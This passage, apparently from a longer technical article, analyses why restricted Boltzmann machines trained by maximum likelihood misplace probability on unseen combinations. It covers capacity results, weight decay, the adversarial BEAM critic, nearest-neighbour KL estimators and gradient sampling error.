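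On its own, that objective would lead to a model that always generates the single most probable picture. Huszár therefore adds the entropy of Q, which rewards variety, and this gives the reverse KL. On this account, maximum likelihood minimises the KL divergence in the wrong direction. An underpowered model trained with it can generate everything seen in the data, but as a result it also generates things that nobody has ever seen.

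The two-cluster example supports the first half of the argument. Samples from the wide Gaussian have an average surprisal of 6.8 nats, compared with 2.1 for real data. But samples from the Gaussian on one cluster also score 2.1, so this observer could not tell a model that ignores half of the data from a perfect one. A model that always generated the number 5 would score even lower, at 1.6. The entropy term rules out such a model, but Huszár adds it to enforce diversity rather than deriving it from the observer's judgment. Surprisal is an incomplete measure of quality for someone who needs a representative range of samples, such as a biologist exploring possible protein sequences.

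Huszár also acknowledges that the reverse KL is impractical. Maximum likelihood needs only samples from P, which a dataset provides, whereas the reverse KL requires the value of P(x) at every point the model generates. Physicists can sometimes compute this up to a constant from a known energy function, but no such formula exists for photographs or handwritten digits. Huszár proposed a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence as a substitute, which compares P and Q with a mixture of the two. Minimising this divergence is equivalent to minimising the forward KL when the mixture is nearly all Q, and the reverse KL when it is nearly all P. One can approximate it with adversarial training by varying the proportions of real and generated samples that the second network receives.

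Li and Malik (2018), in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, defended the likelihood by considering the case where only the training examples are available. Replacing P with P̂, the distribution of those examples, makes the reverse KL infinite for any model that gives probability to anything outside the training set, so minimising it would rule out generalisation. Under the forward KL, the model must give every example some probability but may also give probability to new states. An RBM gives every state some probability, so its reverse KL against a finite training set is always infinite unless the set contains every possible state. Anyone who trains an RBM on the reverse KL therefore has to modify the objective first.

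The noise that Zhang and colleagues add is one such modification. It turns each training example into a small bell curve, so the data distribution is above zero everywhere and the reverse KL is finite. The width of the noise determines how far from the examples the model can place probability before the penalty becomes large. This formally resolves Li and Malik's objection, but how well the model generalises now depends on whether images close to the training examples in pixel values are usually also possible under P.

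Li and Malik also argue that better-looking samples need not mean a better model. They distinguish precision, the ability to generate plausible samples, from recall, the ability to generate everything in the data. An objective that lets a model drop clusters can improve precision by giving up recall. If recall is guaranteed, any gain in precision is a real improvement.

Maximum likelihood does not fully give that guarantee. It prevents a model from leaving out a cluster completely, but the penalty for giving one too little probability can be small, as with the uneven digit counts discussed earlier. An otherwise perfect model of ten equally common digits that generates one of them a tenth as often as it should loses only 0.14 nats.

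Li and Malik propose improving poor samples by increasing the model's capacity instead of changing the objective. Huszár takes the model as fixed, and a fixed model must trade off covering the data against avoiding implausible samples. A larger model can do better on both. Li and Malik concede that a model with infinite capacity would memorise a finite training set under any of these objectives. Extra capacity therefore helps only as long as the dataset is large enough to constrain the model.

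The experiments on this dispute are suggestive at best. Li and Malik trained networks by a method equivalent to maximum likelihood under certain conditions, and reported diverse, reasonably sharp digits. Their networks scored 257 on MNIST, against 225 for a generative adversarial network, but the score is a Parzen window estimate, and 10,000 stored cluster centres had outscored real training images on that measure. Zhang and colleagues obtained sharper digits from the reverse KL than from the forward KL, but the two runs used noise of different widths (0.8 and 0.2), and the reverse-KL model was first trained on the forward KL to keep it from collapsing.

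The best evidence that the objective matters at a fixed capacity comes from larger image models. In *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from diffusion models that had finished likelihood-based training, and attributed the remaining flaws in their samples to the forward KL spreading probability too widely. They kept the architecture and continued training with an objective that raises the probability of real images relative to images generated by a frozen copy of the model. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models, fell from 1.79 to 1.30 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.96 to 1.26 on 512-by-512-pixel ImageNet images.

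The number of parameters stayed the same, so the original networks must have been able to represent distributions with better samples than those that likelihood-based training found. This does not prove that the forward KL caused the worse samples, because the original training maximised only a bound on the likelihood and may have stopped short of the optimum. Zheng and colleagues also show that some settings of their objective lead to a distribution more concentrated than the data, so part of the improvement could come from this extra concentration rather than a closer match to P. FID does not measure misplaced probability directly, and measuring it would require a dataset for which P is known.

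## How does an RBM produce combinations that never occurred in the data?

An RBM builds each image from features, one for every hidden unit that is on. Any set of features can appear together unless the weights make that set improbable. If some training images have one feature and others have a second, the model may generate an image with both, even if no training image does.

### One factor for each hidden unit

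Let H be the number of hidden units, since m now stands for the share of misplaced probability. Substituting the free energy into Q(v) = exp(−F(v))/Z gives a product:

Q(v) = (1/Z) · exp(Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ) · Πⱼ [1 + exp(cⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢWᵢⱼ)]

In *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, Hinton (2002) defines a product of experts as a model that multiplies several simple distributions and rescales the result. An RBM is a product of experts with one expert per hidden unit, and each expert is a mixture of two distributions. When the hidden unit is off, each pixel is equally likely to be on or off, and when the unit is on, its weights set the log odds of each pixel.

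A single expert can be very vague, and it doesn't have to model a whole image. Hinton notes that the product can fit well even if each expert wastes much of its probability, provided that different experts waste it in different places. One can picture the product as every expert drawing an image independently, with a draw kept only if all the images match.

Hinton shows this side effect with points in a plane that form tight clusters on a grid, with one grid position left empty. The model has 15 experts, each a mixture of a uniform distribution and a Gaussian. After training, each cluster lies where two long, thin Gaussians cross, so one expert can help represent several clusters. Of 300 points Hinton drew from the trained model, some fell at the empty position, where the experts that cross had learned their shapes from other clusters. If rows and columns combine freely under P, the model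 has correctly filled in a state missing from the data, but if something rules out that combination, the probability there is misplaced.

### A mixture whose components share parameters

Summing over the hidden states gives a different view of the same distribution:

Q(v) = Σₕ Q(h) · Q(v|h)

An RBM's distribution over images is a mixture with one component for each of the 2ᴴ hidden states. Within a component the pixels are independent, and pixel i is on with probability σ(bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhⱼ). The digit model with 400 hidden units has 2⁴⁰⁰ components but only about 315,000 parameters, so training cannot adjust every component separately. Montúfar reports that when H is at most three quarters of the number of visible units, an ordinary mixture needs all 2ᴴ components to represent everything the RBM can.

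Consider two hidden units. Once training has set the log odds for neither unit on, for only unit 1 on and for only unit 2 on, it has also set them for both on, because the two units' weights simply add. The probability of that hidden state comes from the same parameters:

Q(h) ∝ exp(Σⱼ cⱼhⱼ) · Πᵢ [1 + exp(bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhⱼ)]

With the other hidden units fixed, a pixel affects whether two units tend to be on together only if both have a nonzero weight to it. Weights of the same sign make the pair more likely to be on together than if the units were independent, and weights of opposite sign make it less likely. An RBM can therefore stop two units' features from appearing together only if the units have weights of opposite sign to some of the same pixels. Units whose features are in separate parts of an image have no such pixels unless training also gives them weights outside their own parts.

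Hinton trained an RBM with 500 hidden units on 8,000 images of handwritten digits, and about a third of the units were on for each image. There are more than 10¹³⁰ ways to choose a third of 500 units, so the training images can produce only a tiny fraction of these combinations. Hinton also trained separate models on 4s and 6s and added a second hidden layer that learned which first-layer features occur together. Leaving out the second layer's score made the two digits considerably harder to separate. Hinton presumes that the second layer captures correlations between features that the first layer misses. This result is consistent with the idea that a single hidden layer can make some wrong combinations too probable, although the experiment measured classification rather than sampling.

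### Four pixels and two patterns

Suppose that images have four pixels and the data consist of 1100 and 0011, half each. An RBM has two hidden units, one connected only to the left two pixels and one only to the right two. The hidden units share no pixels, so the two halves of the image are independent:

Q(v) = Q_left(v₁v₂) · Q_right(v₃v₄)

In the data each half is 11 half of the time and 00 the other half. Each half of the model is a copy of the two-unit RBM from earlier, which reproduces these frequencies as its weights grow. The maximum-likelihood fit therefore approaches this distribution:

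| Image | P | Maximum-likelihood fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0011 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1111 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0000 | 0 | 1/4 |

Half of the samples are 1111 or 0000, which never occur in the data. The forward KL is ln 2 (0.69 nats), which is the −ln(1 − m) penalty at m = 1/2. No weights in this network can lower it, because the model's halves are independent, so its forward KL is at least the mutual information between the halves in the data (how much one half reveals about the other), which is ln 2. The reverse-KL fit with the same connections keeps only one of the two patterns, since independent halves cannot produce both without also producing 1111 and 0000.

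The same fault becomes far worse with more parts. If the training data are two complementary 20-pixel images, each made of ten two-pixel blocks, and the model has one hidden unit per block, the fitted model spreads its probability evenly over 1,024 combinations of blocks. Only two of these are training images, so 99.8% of the probability is misplaced. The forward KL is 6.2 nats, compared with 13.2 nats for a model that gives every 20-pixel image the same probability. Learning the blocks improves the log-likelihood by 6.9 nats, yet only about one sample in 500 is a training image.

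A standard RBM connects every hidden unit to every pixel, and the likelihood gradient uses the connections that the four-pixel model lacks. If we add a connection of weight zero from the left unit to pixel 3 in that model at w = 4, its positive phase is 0.009, because the left unit is almost never on when pixel 3 is on in the data. Its negative phase is 0.25, because the model turns them on independently. A gradient step therefore makes the weight negative, which makes 1111 less probable.

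A single hidden unit can make the excess arbitrarily small. Suppose the visible biases are K, K, −K, −K, the weights are −2K, −2K, 2K, 2K and the hidden bias is zero. The most probable image is 1100 when the unit is off and 0011 when it is on. Given the unit's state, each pixel independently takes its intended value with probability σ(K). The misplaced share is 40% at K = 2, 7% at K = 4 and 1% at K = 6, and it approaches zero as K grows. This model has nine parameters, one fewer than the model with separate halves, so the difference lies in which pixels each hidden unit can affect.

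### How many hidden units are enough?

The single unit works as a switch between two whole images, and a dataset with thousands of images may need many such units. Le Roux and Bengio (2008), in *Representational Power of Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Deep Belief Networks*, proved that adding a hidden unit can lower the forward KL whenever it is above zero, and that k + 1 hidden units can approximate any distribution over k patterns as closely as desired.

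Le Roux and Bengio's construction starts with all parameters at zero, so every image is equally probable. Each new hidden unit then detects one pattern. It multiplies that pattern's unnormalized probability by 1 + exp(λ), and as the weights grow, its factor for every other image tends to 1. λ sets how much more probable the pattern becomes, while all other images lose probability in the same proportion. After k such steps, the k patterns have the right relative frequencies, and raising every λ pushes the probability of the remaining images towards zero. On 784-pixel images, λ must reach about 532 before 60,000 equally common patterns have half of the total probability. Le Roux and Bengio call the construction impractical because it can need as many hidden units as there are examples, and they note that it doesn't show how to find good parameters by training.

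Montúfar and Ay (2010), in *Refinements of Universal Approximation Results for Deep Belief Networks and Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, reduced the number of hidden units needed by showing that one hidden unit can adjust the probabilities of two patterns independently if they differ in a single pixel. If k such pairs cover the data, k − 1 hidden units are enough. The images 1100 and 0011 differ in every pixel, so they need two pairs and therefore one hidden unit, as found above. In general, N different training images need at most N − 1 hidden units.

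Montúfar shows that 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 hidden units are enough for an RBM to represent every possible distribution over n pixels, and that it needs at least 2ⁿ/(n + 1) − 1, based on counting parameters. For four pixels, the minimum is still unknown but lies between 3 and 6. For 784 pixels, the lower limit is about 10²³³, so any practical RBM of digits can represent only some distributions.

Montúfar and colleagues proved that the best-fitting RBM with n visible and H hidden units has a forward KL of at most about (n − 1) − log₂(H + 1) bits from any target. Doubling the number of hidden units lowers this limit by only about one bit. For 784 pixels and 400 hidden units, the limit is 774 bits, or 537 nats, which is too loose to predict how well an RBM fits digits. The worst targets for an RBM without hidden units are pairs of complementary images such as 1100 and 0011, but adding one hidden unit is enough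 to fit them perfectly. Montúfar also reports that the average error over randomly chosen targets is much lower than the maximum.

In Montúfar's example from earlier, with three pixels and two hidden units, the hardest target to fit makes the four images with an even number of ones equally common. The four with an odd number are just as hard. For the even images, the smallest possible forward KL is half of ln 2, or 0.35 nats. One of the best fits correctly gives 1/4 each to 000 and 011, but spreads the remaining half evenly over 100, 101, 110 and 111. This puts 25% of its probability on 100 and 111, which never occur in the data. More data or more accurate sampling can't improve its likelihood, but a third hidden unit can remove the error.

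An RBM does not need to be enormous to model longer strings with an even number of ones. *On the Representational Efficiency of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* shows that RBMs can efficiently represent any distribution in which a string's probability depends only on how many ones it has. It also gives the first known example of a distribution that RBMs provably cannot represent efficiently, under a realistic limit on the size of the weights. An RBM that seems to have plenty of hidden units can therefore still fit poorly, either because of the structure of the data or because training failed.

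### A large RBM can reproduce its training sample

An RBM with enough hidden units can stop producing the wrong combinations, but it may also stop producing valid ones that are missing from the training sample. Kaplan, Nordman and Vardeman (2016), in *Properties and Bayesian fitting of restricted Boltzmann machines*, point out that no distribution gives a training sample a higher likelihood than P̂, the sample's empirical distribution. Since a large enough RBM can approximate P̂, strict maximum likelihood leads it to copy the sample without smoothing. Some parameters must then grow without limit to push the probability of states missing from the sample toward zero.

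A toy dataset from Le Roux and Bengio's paper makes it easy to calculate how much training log-likelihood a model loses by giving probability to valid strings it hasn't seen. The dataset consists of strings of ten bits with a run of one, two or three ones among zeros, or the reverse. There are 60 such strings, and they trained on 40 and kept 20 for testing. An RBM with 39 hidden units could in principle give each training string a probability of 1/40 and the other 20 almost none. Its log-likelihood on the training strings would be −3.69 nats per string, against −4.09 for the true distribution, which gives each string 1/60. The difference is −ln(1 − 1/3), because the true distribution puts a third of its probability on the unseen strings. The loss would be the same if that third were on invalid strings.

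Most RBMs used in practice are well short of this limit. Hinton's had 500 hidden units for 8,000 images. N − 1 hidden units are always enough to copy N training examples, though a smaller RBM may still copy some datasets. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) reports that, in practice, RBMs can fit complicated data and generate new samples faithful to the underlying distribution. It also cites theoretical work that predicts the critical amount of data an RBM needs for training. Kaplan and colleagues are more sceptical of RBMs as generators, but their argument concerns an exact fit by a very large model.

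Their simulations give another reason to avoid huge weights. They drew random parameters of varying average size for RBMs with one to four units in each layer. With larger parameters, more of the models placed nearly all their probability on a few states, and a small change to an image could change its probability sharply. Both problems appeared more easily in larger models.

### What weight decay changes

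Weight decay limits the size of the weights by subtracting a penalty from the log-likelihood:

L − (λ/2) · Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ²

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, and each training step also shrinks every weight in proportion to its size. In the four-pixel model with one hidden unit, if the biases and weights keep the symmetric form above, the best K is finite:

| Penalty strength λ | Best K | Misplaced share |
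|---|---|---|
| 0 | Grows without limit | Approaches 0 |
| 0.0001 | 6.0 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 4.1 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 87.5% |

At λ = 0.2 the weights shrink to zero and all 16 images are equally probable. At λ = 0.001 nearly all of the misplaced probability is on images that differ from 1100 or 0011 by one pixel, while 1111 and 0000 get less than 0.03% each. Weight decay therefore blurs the patterns in this model. The model with separate halves recombined them even without a penalty. Weight decay can also make recombination more likely, because it penalizes the weights that stop two features from appearing together.

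Kaplan and colleagues tested a Bayesian relative of weight decay on an RBM with four visible and four hidden units. Their prior favoured small parameters and held the weights closer to zero than the biases. Fitted to 5,000 samples from a known RBM, the most exact of their methods estimated the true probabilities better than the sample frequencies did. However, the known RBM's weights were all smaller than 0.01 in size, so a prior that pulls weights towards zero was likely to help. The method also needs exact sums that are infeasible for an RBM of realistic size.

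When the data are a sample from a larger set of valid states, the blur can be useful. In the ten-bit example, weight decay would keep some probability on the 20 unseen valid strings, but also on the 964 invalid ones. The penalty depends only on the size of the weights, not on which unseen strings are valid. An unseen valid string gains more than an invalid one only if the RBM's learned features happen to favour it.

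## What did the 2018 experiments that blamed the likelihood objective show?

Fisher and colleagues trained RBMs on Gaussian mixtures, handwritten digits and faces, and argued that the likelihood objective causes RBMs to produce poor samples. On the digits, likelihood training lowered the estimated forward KL but raised the estimated reverse KL, and adding a second objective brought the reverse KL back down. The mixtures are weaker evidence against the likelihood, because RBMs of the size they used can represent all three mixtures almost exactly, so the best likelihood fit leaves the gaps between the Gaussians empty.

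### An argument from noise

Fisher and colleagues start from Le Roux and Bengio's proof that an RBM with enough hidden units can represent essentially any distribution, and infer that the difficulties must arise during training. They blame noise in the gradient. Each update estimates both phases of the gradient from a limited number of samples, so two models are indistinguishable during training if their log-likelihoods differ by less than the estimation error. Models with a low forward KL but a high reverse KL far outnumber models with both low, so random errors tend to move training towards a high reverse KL. Fisher and colleagues call this tendency an entropic force, and expect it to produce spurious modes, an over-smoothed distribution, or both.

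The claim about numbers is plausible, because the −ln(1 − m) penalty is the same wherever the misplaced probability goes, so every way of arranging it gives another model with the same forward KL. But the argument also needs the noise to be large enough to hide differences in likelihood, and Fisher and colleagues did not measure the noise. In the earlier example of two unit-variance clusters 10 apart, a single wide Gaussian scores 0.94 nats per example below the true mixture. The difference between the two models' log-probabilities has a standard deviation of about 0.71 nats across examples, so its average over a batch of 100 has a standard error of only 0.07 nats. A single batch is therefore enough to distinguish the model that fills the gap between the clusters from the one that leaves it empty. Noise of this size could hide the penalty for misplacing a few per cent of the probability,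 but not the penalty for ignoring the clusters altogether.

If noise raises the reverse KL, larger batches and smaller learning rates should lower it. Fisher and colleagues do not report testing this.

### A divergence that needs only samples

Physicists who know the energy function of their target can train an RBM on the reverse KL directly, as *Ratio Divergence Learning Using Target Energy in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2024) recounts. Fisher and colleagues, who have only samples from P, use a substitute that they call the discriminator divergence:

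D(P, Q) = −Σᵥ Q(v) ln [2P(v) / (P(v) + Q(v))]

In an equal mix of real examples and model samples, a state v has probability P(v)/(P(v) + Q(v)) of being real. The ideal discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a state is real or from the model, would output this probability. A classifier trained on samples can approximate it without knowing P, and it is the only quantity needed to calculate D.

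Fisher and colleagues describe D as an upper bound on the reverse KL, which is true once one adds ln 2 to it. With M for the equal mixture of P and Q, the exact relation is

D(P, Q) = KL(Q||P) − KL(Q||M)

The last term is always between 0 and ln 2, so D is at most 0.69 nats below the reverse KL and never above it. For a wide Gaussian fitted to two clusters, D therefore rises as steeply as the reverse KL when the clusters move apart. Fisher and colleagues argue against the likelihood by plotting both alongside the forward KL, which rises slowly.

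### The critic

A Boltzmann Encoded Adversarial Machine (BEAM) is an RBM trained on a weighted sum of two objectives. Training minimises

C = −γL − (1 − γ)A

where L is the log-likelihood, γ is a weight between 0 and 1, and A is the average score that a critic gives to the model's samples. The critic is a function that scores how realistic a sample is. Fisher and colleagues apply it to the hidden units, on the grounds that these already summarise the image and a simple critic should therefore be enough.

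The critic is a nearest-neighbour rule, which needs no training. It stores the hidden states of the previous batch of real examples and the previous batch of model samples. For a new sample, it finds the k closest stored states, counts the number j that came from real examples, and returns 2j/k − 1. If one of five neighbours is real, the score is −0.6. The experiments use a version in which closer neighbours count for more. The gradient of A for a weight is the covariance, over the model's samples, between the critic's score and vᵢhⱼ, so this term increases the weight if samples with both units on score higher than average. Training uses the same samples for this gradient and the negative phase, so it takes about as much computation as ordinary PCD.

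The four-pixel model from the previous section has one hidden unit for each half of the image. The data, 1100 and 0011, always switch on exactly one of the two hidden units, but half of the fitted model's samples switch on both or neither. An ideal critic scores those samples −1 and the others 1/3. The resulting gradient is zero for every existing weight, so adversarial training cannot repair this model either. If we add a connection of weight zero from the left unit to pixel 3, its adversarial gradient is −0.17 and its likelihood gradient is −0.25. Both gradients move the new weight in the direction that removes the impossible image 1111, and the likelihood gradient is larger in magnitude.

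This critic is not the one that the discriminator divergence calls for. That divergence needs the logarithm of the discriminator's output, but Fisher and colleagues obtained better results with a linear score, (P − Q)/(P + Q) in the ideal case. Its average over Q is

A = −½ Σ (P − Q)² / (P + Q)

where the sum runs over hidden states. This expression does not change if P and Q trade places. If the critic could compare the distributions of images directly, a model that misplaced half of its probability would lose 1/3, and so would a model that covered only half of the data perfectly. The discriminator divergence is infinite for the first model and 0.41 nats for the second. The experiments therefore tested the likelihood combined with a bounded, symmetric penalty, and not with an approximate reverse KL. Fisher and colleagues also compute the gradient as if the critic stayed fixed while the weights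 change, so training follows this penalty only approximately.

### The temperature-driven sampler

Fisher and colleagues also changed how they sample the negative phase. They give each stored Gibbs chain state, which they call a fantasy particle, its own inverse temperature β. This β multiplies the energy, so a particle with a small β crosses barriers easily and can leave a spurious mode. β changes at random at every Gibbs step, with a long-run mean of 1, a standard deviation of about 0.9 and a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive steps. At those settings, about 35% of the particles have a β below 0.5 at any moment and so face barriers less than half the normal height.

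Parallel tempering, an older method, also runs chains at several temperatures, but it swaps states between them so that the samples at β = 1 come exactly from Q. The driven sampler uses particles at all temperatures, so its samples come from a distribution with fatter tails than Q. Fisher and colleagues mention that reweighting could correct this, but they did not find it necessary.

The correction may matter more than they suggest. For a single Gaussian, if β multiplies the whole energy as in their formula, the variance of the driven samples averages 1/(1 − 0.9²), or 5.3, times the model's. Training matches the driven samples to the data, so the fitted variance would be too small. The driven sampler could therefore improve samples partly by mixing faster and partly by making the model more concentrated than maximum likelihood would.

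### Gaussian mixtures

The first datasets were two clusters on a line, eight clusters in a circle, and 25 clusters on a 5-by-5 grid. Fisher and colleagues compared five models on them. Two were generative adversarial networks, one standard and one Wasserstein, which trains on an estimated distance between the data and model distributions. The other three were Gaussian RBMs with the same architecture, whose visible units take continuous values with Gaussian noise. The first used ordinary PCD with 100 Gibbs steps per update, the second added the driven sampler, and the third was a BEAM with the driven sampler and equal weights on the two objectives.

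The ordinary RBM missed the clusters in all three datasets and spread its probability across the whole area. Both adversarial networks learned the two clusters and the circle but failed on the grid. The driven sampler improved the RBM, but only the BEAM learned all three datasets. On the grid, both of the BEAM's estimated divergences fell during training, and its samples covered the clusters near the edge before those near the centre.

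The RBM with the driven sampler is the most informative comparison because it kept the likelihood as its objective. Part of the ordinary RBM's failure must come from how PCD estimated the gradient. Fisher, Walsh and others make the same point more strongly in *Training Generative Neural Networks Out-of-Equilibrium*, an unfinished notebook about the sampler. They report large improvements in likelihood training, especially with Gaussian visible units.

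The mixtures were also well within the capacity of these RBMs. Melchior, Wang and Wiskott (2017), in *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics*, write a Gaussian RBM as a mixture with one Gaussian for every hidden state. All the Gaussians have variance σ², and the one for hidden state h is centred at b + Wh. With one hidden unit there are two Gaussians, and training can set their positions and relative weight freely. Setting b = −5, W = 10, the hidden bias to 0 and σ = 1 reproduces the two clusters at −5 and 5 exactly.

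With more units the centres are no longer independent, because switching on two units adds their weight vectors. The model can still fit the other two datasets if the clusters are round, equally wide and well separated. Four hidden units are enough for the circle. Their weight vectors have the length of one side of a regular octagon and point along its four side directions. Eight of the 16 hidden states then place a Gaussian on a corner of the octagon, and the other eight place one nearer the centre with very little weight (about 0.003% of a corner's if the radius is 5σ). Eight units are enough for the grid, four for each coordinate. With suitable biases, each group of four switches on in a fixed order, and each unit moves the Gaussian one cluster further.

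| Dataset | Training examples | Updates (approximate) | Hidden units used | Hidden units that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Circle of eight | 10,000 | 3,000 | 10 | 4 |
| 5-by-5 grid | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20 | 8 |

An ordinary RBM that spread its probability over the gaps was therefore far from its likelihood optimum. This conclusion depends on σ. If σ² were fixed at the variance of the whole dataset, as can happen when the data is rescaled and σ is left at 1, no mixture of such Gaussians could separate the two clusters, and the likelihood optimum would be a single wide Gaussian. Fisher and colleagues do not say whether training adjusted σ. But the BEAM, with the same architecture, did separate the clusters, so a badly chosen σ is unlikely to explain the RBM's failure to do so.

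Melchior and colleagues had already concluded that the reported difficulties with Gaussian RBMs come from the training algorithm rather than the model. On small patches of natural photographs, PCD with one Gibbs step diverged at a learning rate of 0.05, while CD with one step converged. With ten steps, PCD was stable even at a learning rate of 0.1.

Later work recovered separate clusters without an adversary. In *Gaussian-Bernoulli RBMs Without Tears*, Liao, Kornblith and colleagues (2022) trained Gaussian RBMs on 1,000 samples from three clusters, approximating the likelihood gradient with negative chains that started from random noise and ran for 100 steps. Gibbs sampling recovered all three clusters when they were round but failed when they were elongated. Langevin sampling, which moves the visible units down the energy gradient with added noise, recovered all three in both cases, as long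 as an accept-or-reject step corrected its errors. A hybrid of Gibbs and Langevin sampling did so too.

### Handwritten digits

For MNIST, Fisher and colleagues used RBMs with 784 visible and 200 hidden units. They ran only five Gibbs steps per update, which may be too few for the chains to represent Q. Early in training, the hidden units carry little information about the image, so the critic is of no use. They therefore trained the BEAM on the likelihood alone for 25 epochs (passes through the data), then for another 30 with γ = 0.1, which makes the adversarial term dominate.

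On greyscale digits, the estimated forward KL fell for the ordinary RBM, the RBM with the driven sampler and the BEAM, while the reverse KL rose. When the adversary was switched on after epoch 25, the BEAM's reverse KL quickly dropped towards zero, while the two RBMs' kept rising. The ordinary RBM produced no reasonable digits, and the RBM with the driven sampler did slightly better. At the end, the BEAM scored about as well as two fully connected adversarial networks. The BEAM's digits were smooth but somewhat blurry, and the adversarial networks' digits were sharp but blotchy.

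On black-and-white digits the ordinary RBM did much better, although it still ended with a low forward KL and a high reverse KL. The adversary again lowered the reverse KL. In a separate run on MNIST, Fisher and colleagues applied the critic to the pixels instead of the hidden units, and the reverse KL still fell, but much more slowly.

Fisher and colleagues also trained a BEAM on celebrity photographs, which a separate network had compressed into 1,024 features. Its faces were coherent but blurry, while those from two convolutional adversarial networks had sharper detail but were less consistent overall. The experiment included no RBM trained on the likelihood alone, so it doesn't show what effect the likelihood has. They also report that they could get sharper faces by lowering the forward KL while raising the reverse KL, but these faces were less consistent.

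### What the nearest-neighbour estimates measure

The divergences come from samples, through a method that Fisher and colleagues take from Wang, Kulkarni and Verdú's 2009 paper *Divergence estimation for multidimensional densities via κ-nearest-neighbor distances*. Take n samples from P and n′ from Q in d dimensions. For each sample from P, let r be the distance to the nearest other sample from P, and s the distance to the nearest sample from Q. The estimate is

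KL(P||Q) ≈ (d/n) Σ ln(s/r) + ln(n′/(n − 1))

where the sum runs over the samples from P. If Q places little probability near the data, its samples are far away and s is larger than r. Exchanging the two sets gives the reverse KL.

Fisher and colleagues print this formula without the logarithm in the sum. Pérez-Cruz's *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Estimation of Continuous Distributions* and Zhao and Lai's *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* include it. So does *A New Estimator of Kullback–Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (2026), though the last term of its formula differs slightly. Without the logarithm, two identical distributions would have an estimated divergence of about 784 nats on MNIST instead of zero. Since the BEAM's reverse KL fell towards zero, the omission is probably a misprint and not an error in the computation.

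Even with the right formula, the values are hard to interpret in 784 dimensions. The estimate multiplies the average log ratio of distances by 784, so a 1% change in all the ratios moves it by 7.8 nats. Pérez-Cruz used the method to compare MNIST images of 3s with images of 2s, and the estimate levelled off near 260 nats. This means that a 3 was, on average, only 39% further from the nearest 2 than from the nearest other 3. Pérez-Cruz did not believe that 260 nats was the true divergence, because the experiment resampled from only about 7,000 images of each digit. Even so, as few as 20 samples were enough to show that the two sets differ.

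Zhao and Lai prove an upper limit on the method's bias. For densities with sharp boundaries, the limit is proportional to (ln n/n)^(1/d), where n is the size of the smaller sample and d is the number of dimensions. With d = 784, going from 100 samples to a million lowers the limit by about 1%. The limit is a worst case, and real images vary in far fewer than 784 directions, but the theory does not guarantee a small bias at this scale. Fisher and colleagues computed the divergences on small batches of held-out images and averaged them, which reduces the random error but not the bias.

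The bias is also worst when the RBM places probability where data is sparse, which is the error the reverse KL penalizes most. Pérez-Cruz explains that the estimate converges slowly when samples from the first distribution fall where the second has little probability. In the reverse KL, the first distribution is the RBM and the second is the data. If an RBM generates images in a region with no data, the true reverse KL is infinite, but the estimate stays finite.

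On MNIST, the true values of both divergences are infinite for every Gaussian RBM in the comparison, because some pixels near the corners are zero in every greyscale image and a Gaussian RBM adds noise to all pixels. The estimator also assumes that the data has a density, which black-and-white images don't have. The estimates are best read as scores for how closely a model's samples mix with real digits. They support the claim that the BEAM's samples moved closer to real digits, but they don't measure what share of any model's probability was misplaced.

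### Was it the objective?

The digits are a better test of the objective than the mixtures, because 200 hidden units are probably too few to represent the digits exactly, and the choice of objective matters when a model can't represent its data exactly. After epoch 25, the BEAM differed from the RBM with the driven sampler in having an adversary, and its reverse KL fell while the RBM's rose. This result is at least consistent with the claim of Fisher and colleagues.

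The learning rate may have changed at the same point. The paper's table of settings gives 0.001 for the likelihood phase and 0.0001 for the adversarial phase, but doesn't make clear whether the RBMs trained without an adversary also switched to the lower rate. If the paper's account of noise is right, a tenfold smaller learning rate should reduce the reverse KL by itself. PCD chains also keep up better with a model that changes more slowly.

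Liao and colleagues generated better samples of the same digits by improving the sampler, with no adversary. They trained Gaussian RBMs with the same objective, 4,096 hidden units and 100 sampling steps per update. The Fréchet inception distance was 47.5 with Gibbs sampling and 17.5 with their hybrid of Gibbs and Langevin sampling, close to the 16.1 of a variational autoencoder. Their networks were about 20 times as wide as those of Fisher and colleagues, so these results do not show that a likelihood-trained RBM with 200 hidden units could match the BEAM. Testing that would require training an RBM with 200 hidden units, longer chains and the lower learning rate after epoch 25, once with the adversary and once without.

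## How much of the fault lies in the sampling used during training?

The exact likelihood gradient lowers the probability of a region without data whenever the model can do so without fitting the data worse. The gradient estimates used in RBM training often fail to do this because their Gibbs chains rarely reach such regions. When researchers kept the likelihood objective and improved only the sampling, their models' samples came much closer to the data, especially for data in well-separated clusters. Better sampling cannot fix misplaced probability caused by too few hidden units.

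### What the exact gradient does to a misplaced region

As before, A is a region to which P gives no probability, and m is the probability Q gives it. Suppose one hidden unit is on throughout A and off everywhere else. Lowering that unit's bias raises the energy of every state in A by the same amount and doesn't change the energy of any other state. No training example turns the unit on, so the positive phase for its bias is zero. The negative phase is m, so the gradient is −m, and training lowers the bias at a rate proportional to m.

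Let t be the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. For small steps, m then follows

dm/dt = −m²(1 − m)

One factor of m is the strength of the push, and the other reflects how much probability is left to remove. Once m is small, it falls roughly as 1/t. The table starts from a model that misplaces half of its probability.

| Share still misplaced | t | Updates at a learning rate of 0.01 |
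|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 103 | 10,300 |
| 0.1% | 1,005 | 100,500 |

The misplaced probability keeps falling throughout training, but each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long as the last. In a real RBM, the hidden unit responsible may also help to fit some of the data, and the gradient then has to balance that fit against removing the misplaced probability. If an RBM has more hidden units than it needs and still misplaces a large share of its probability after long training, the cause is probably the estimate of the gradient.

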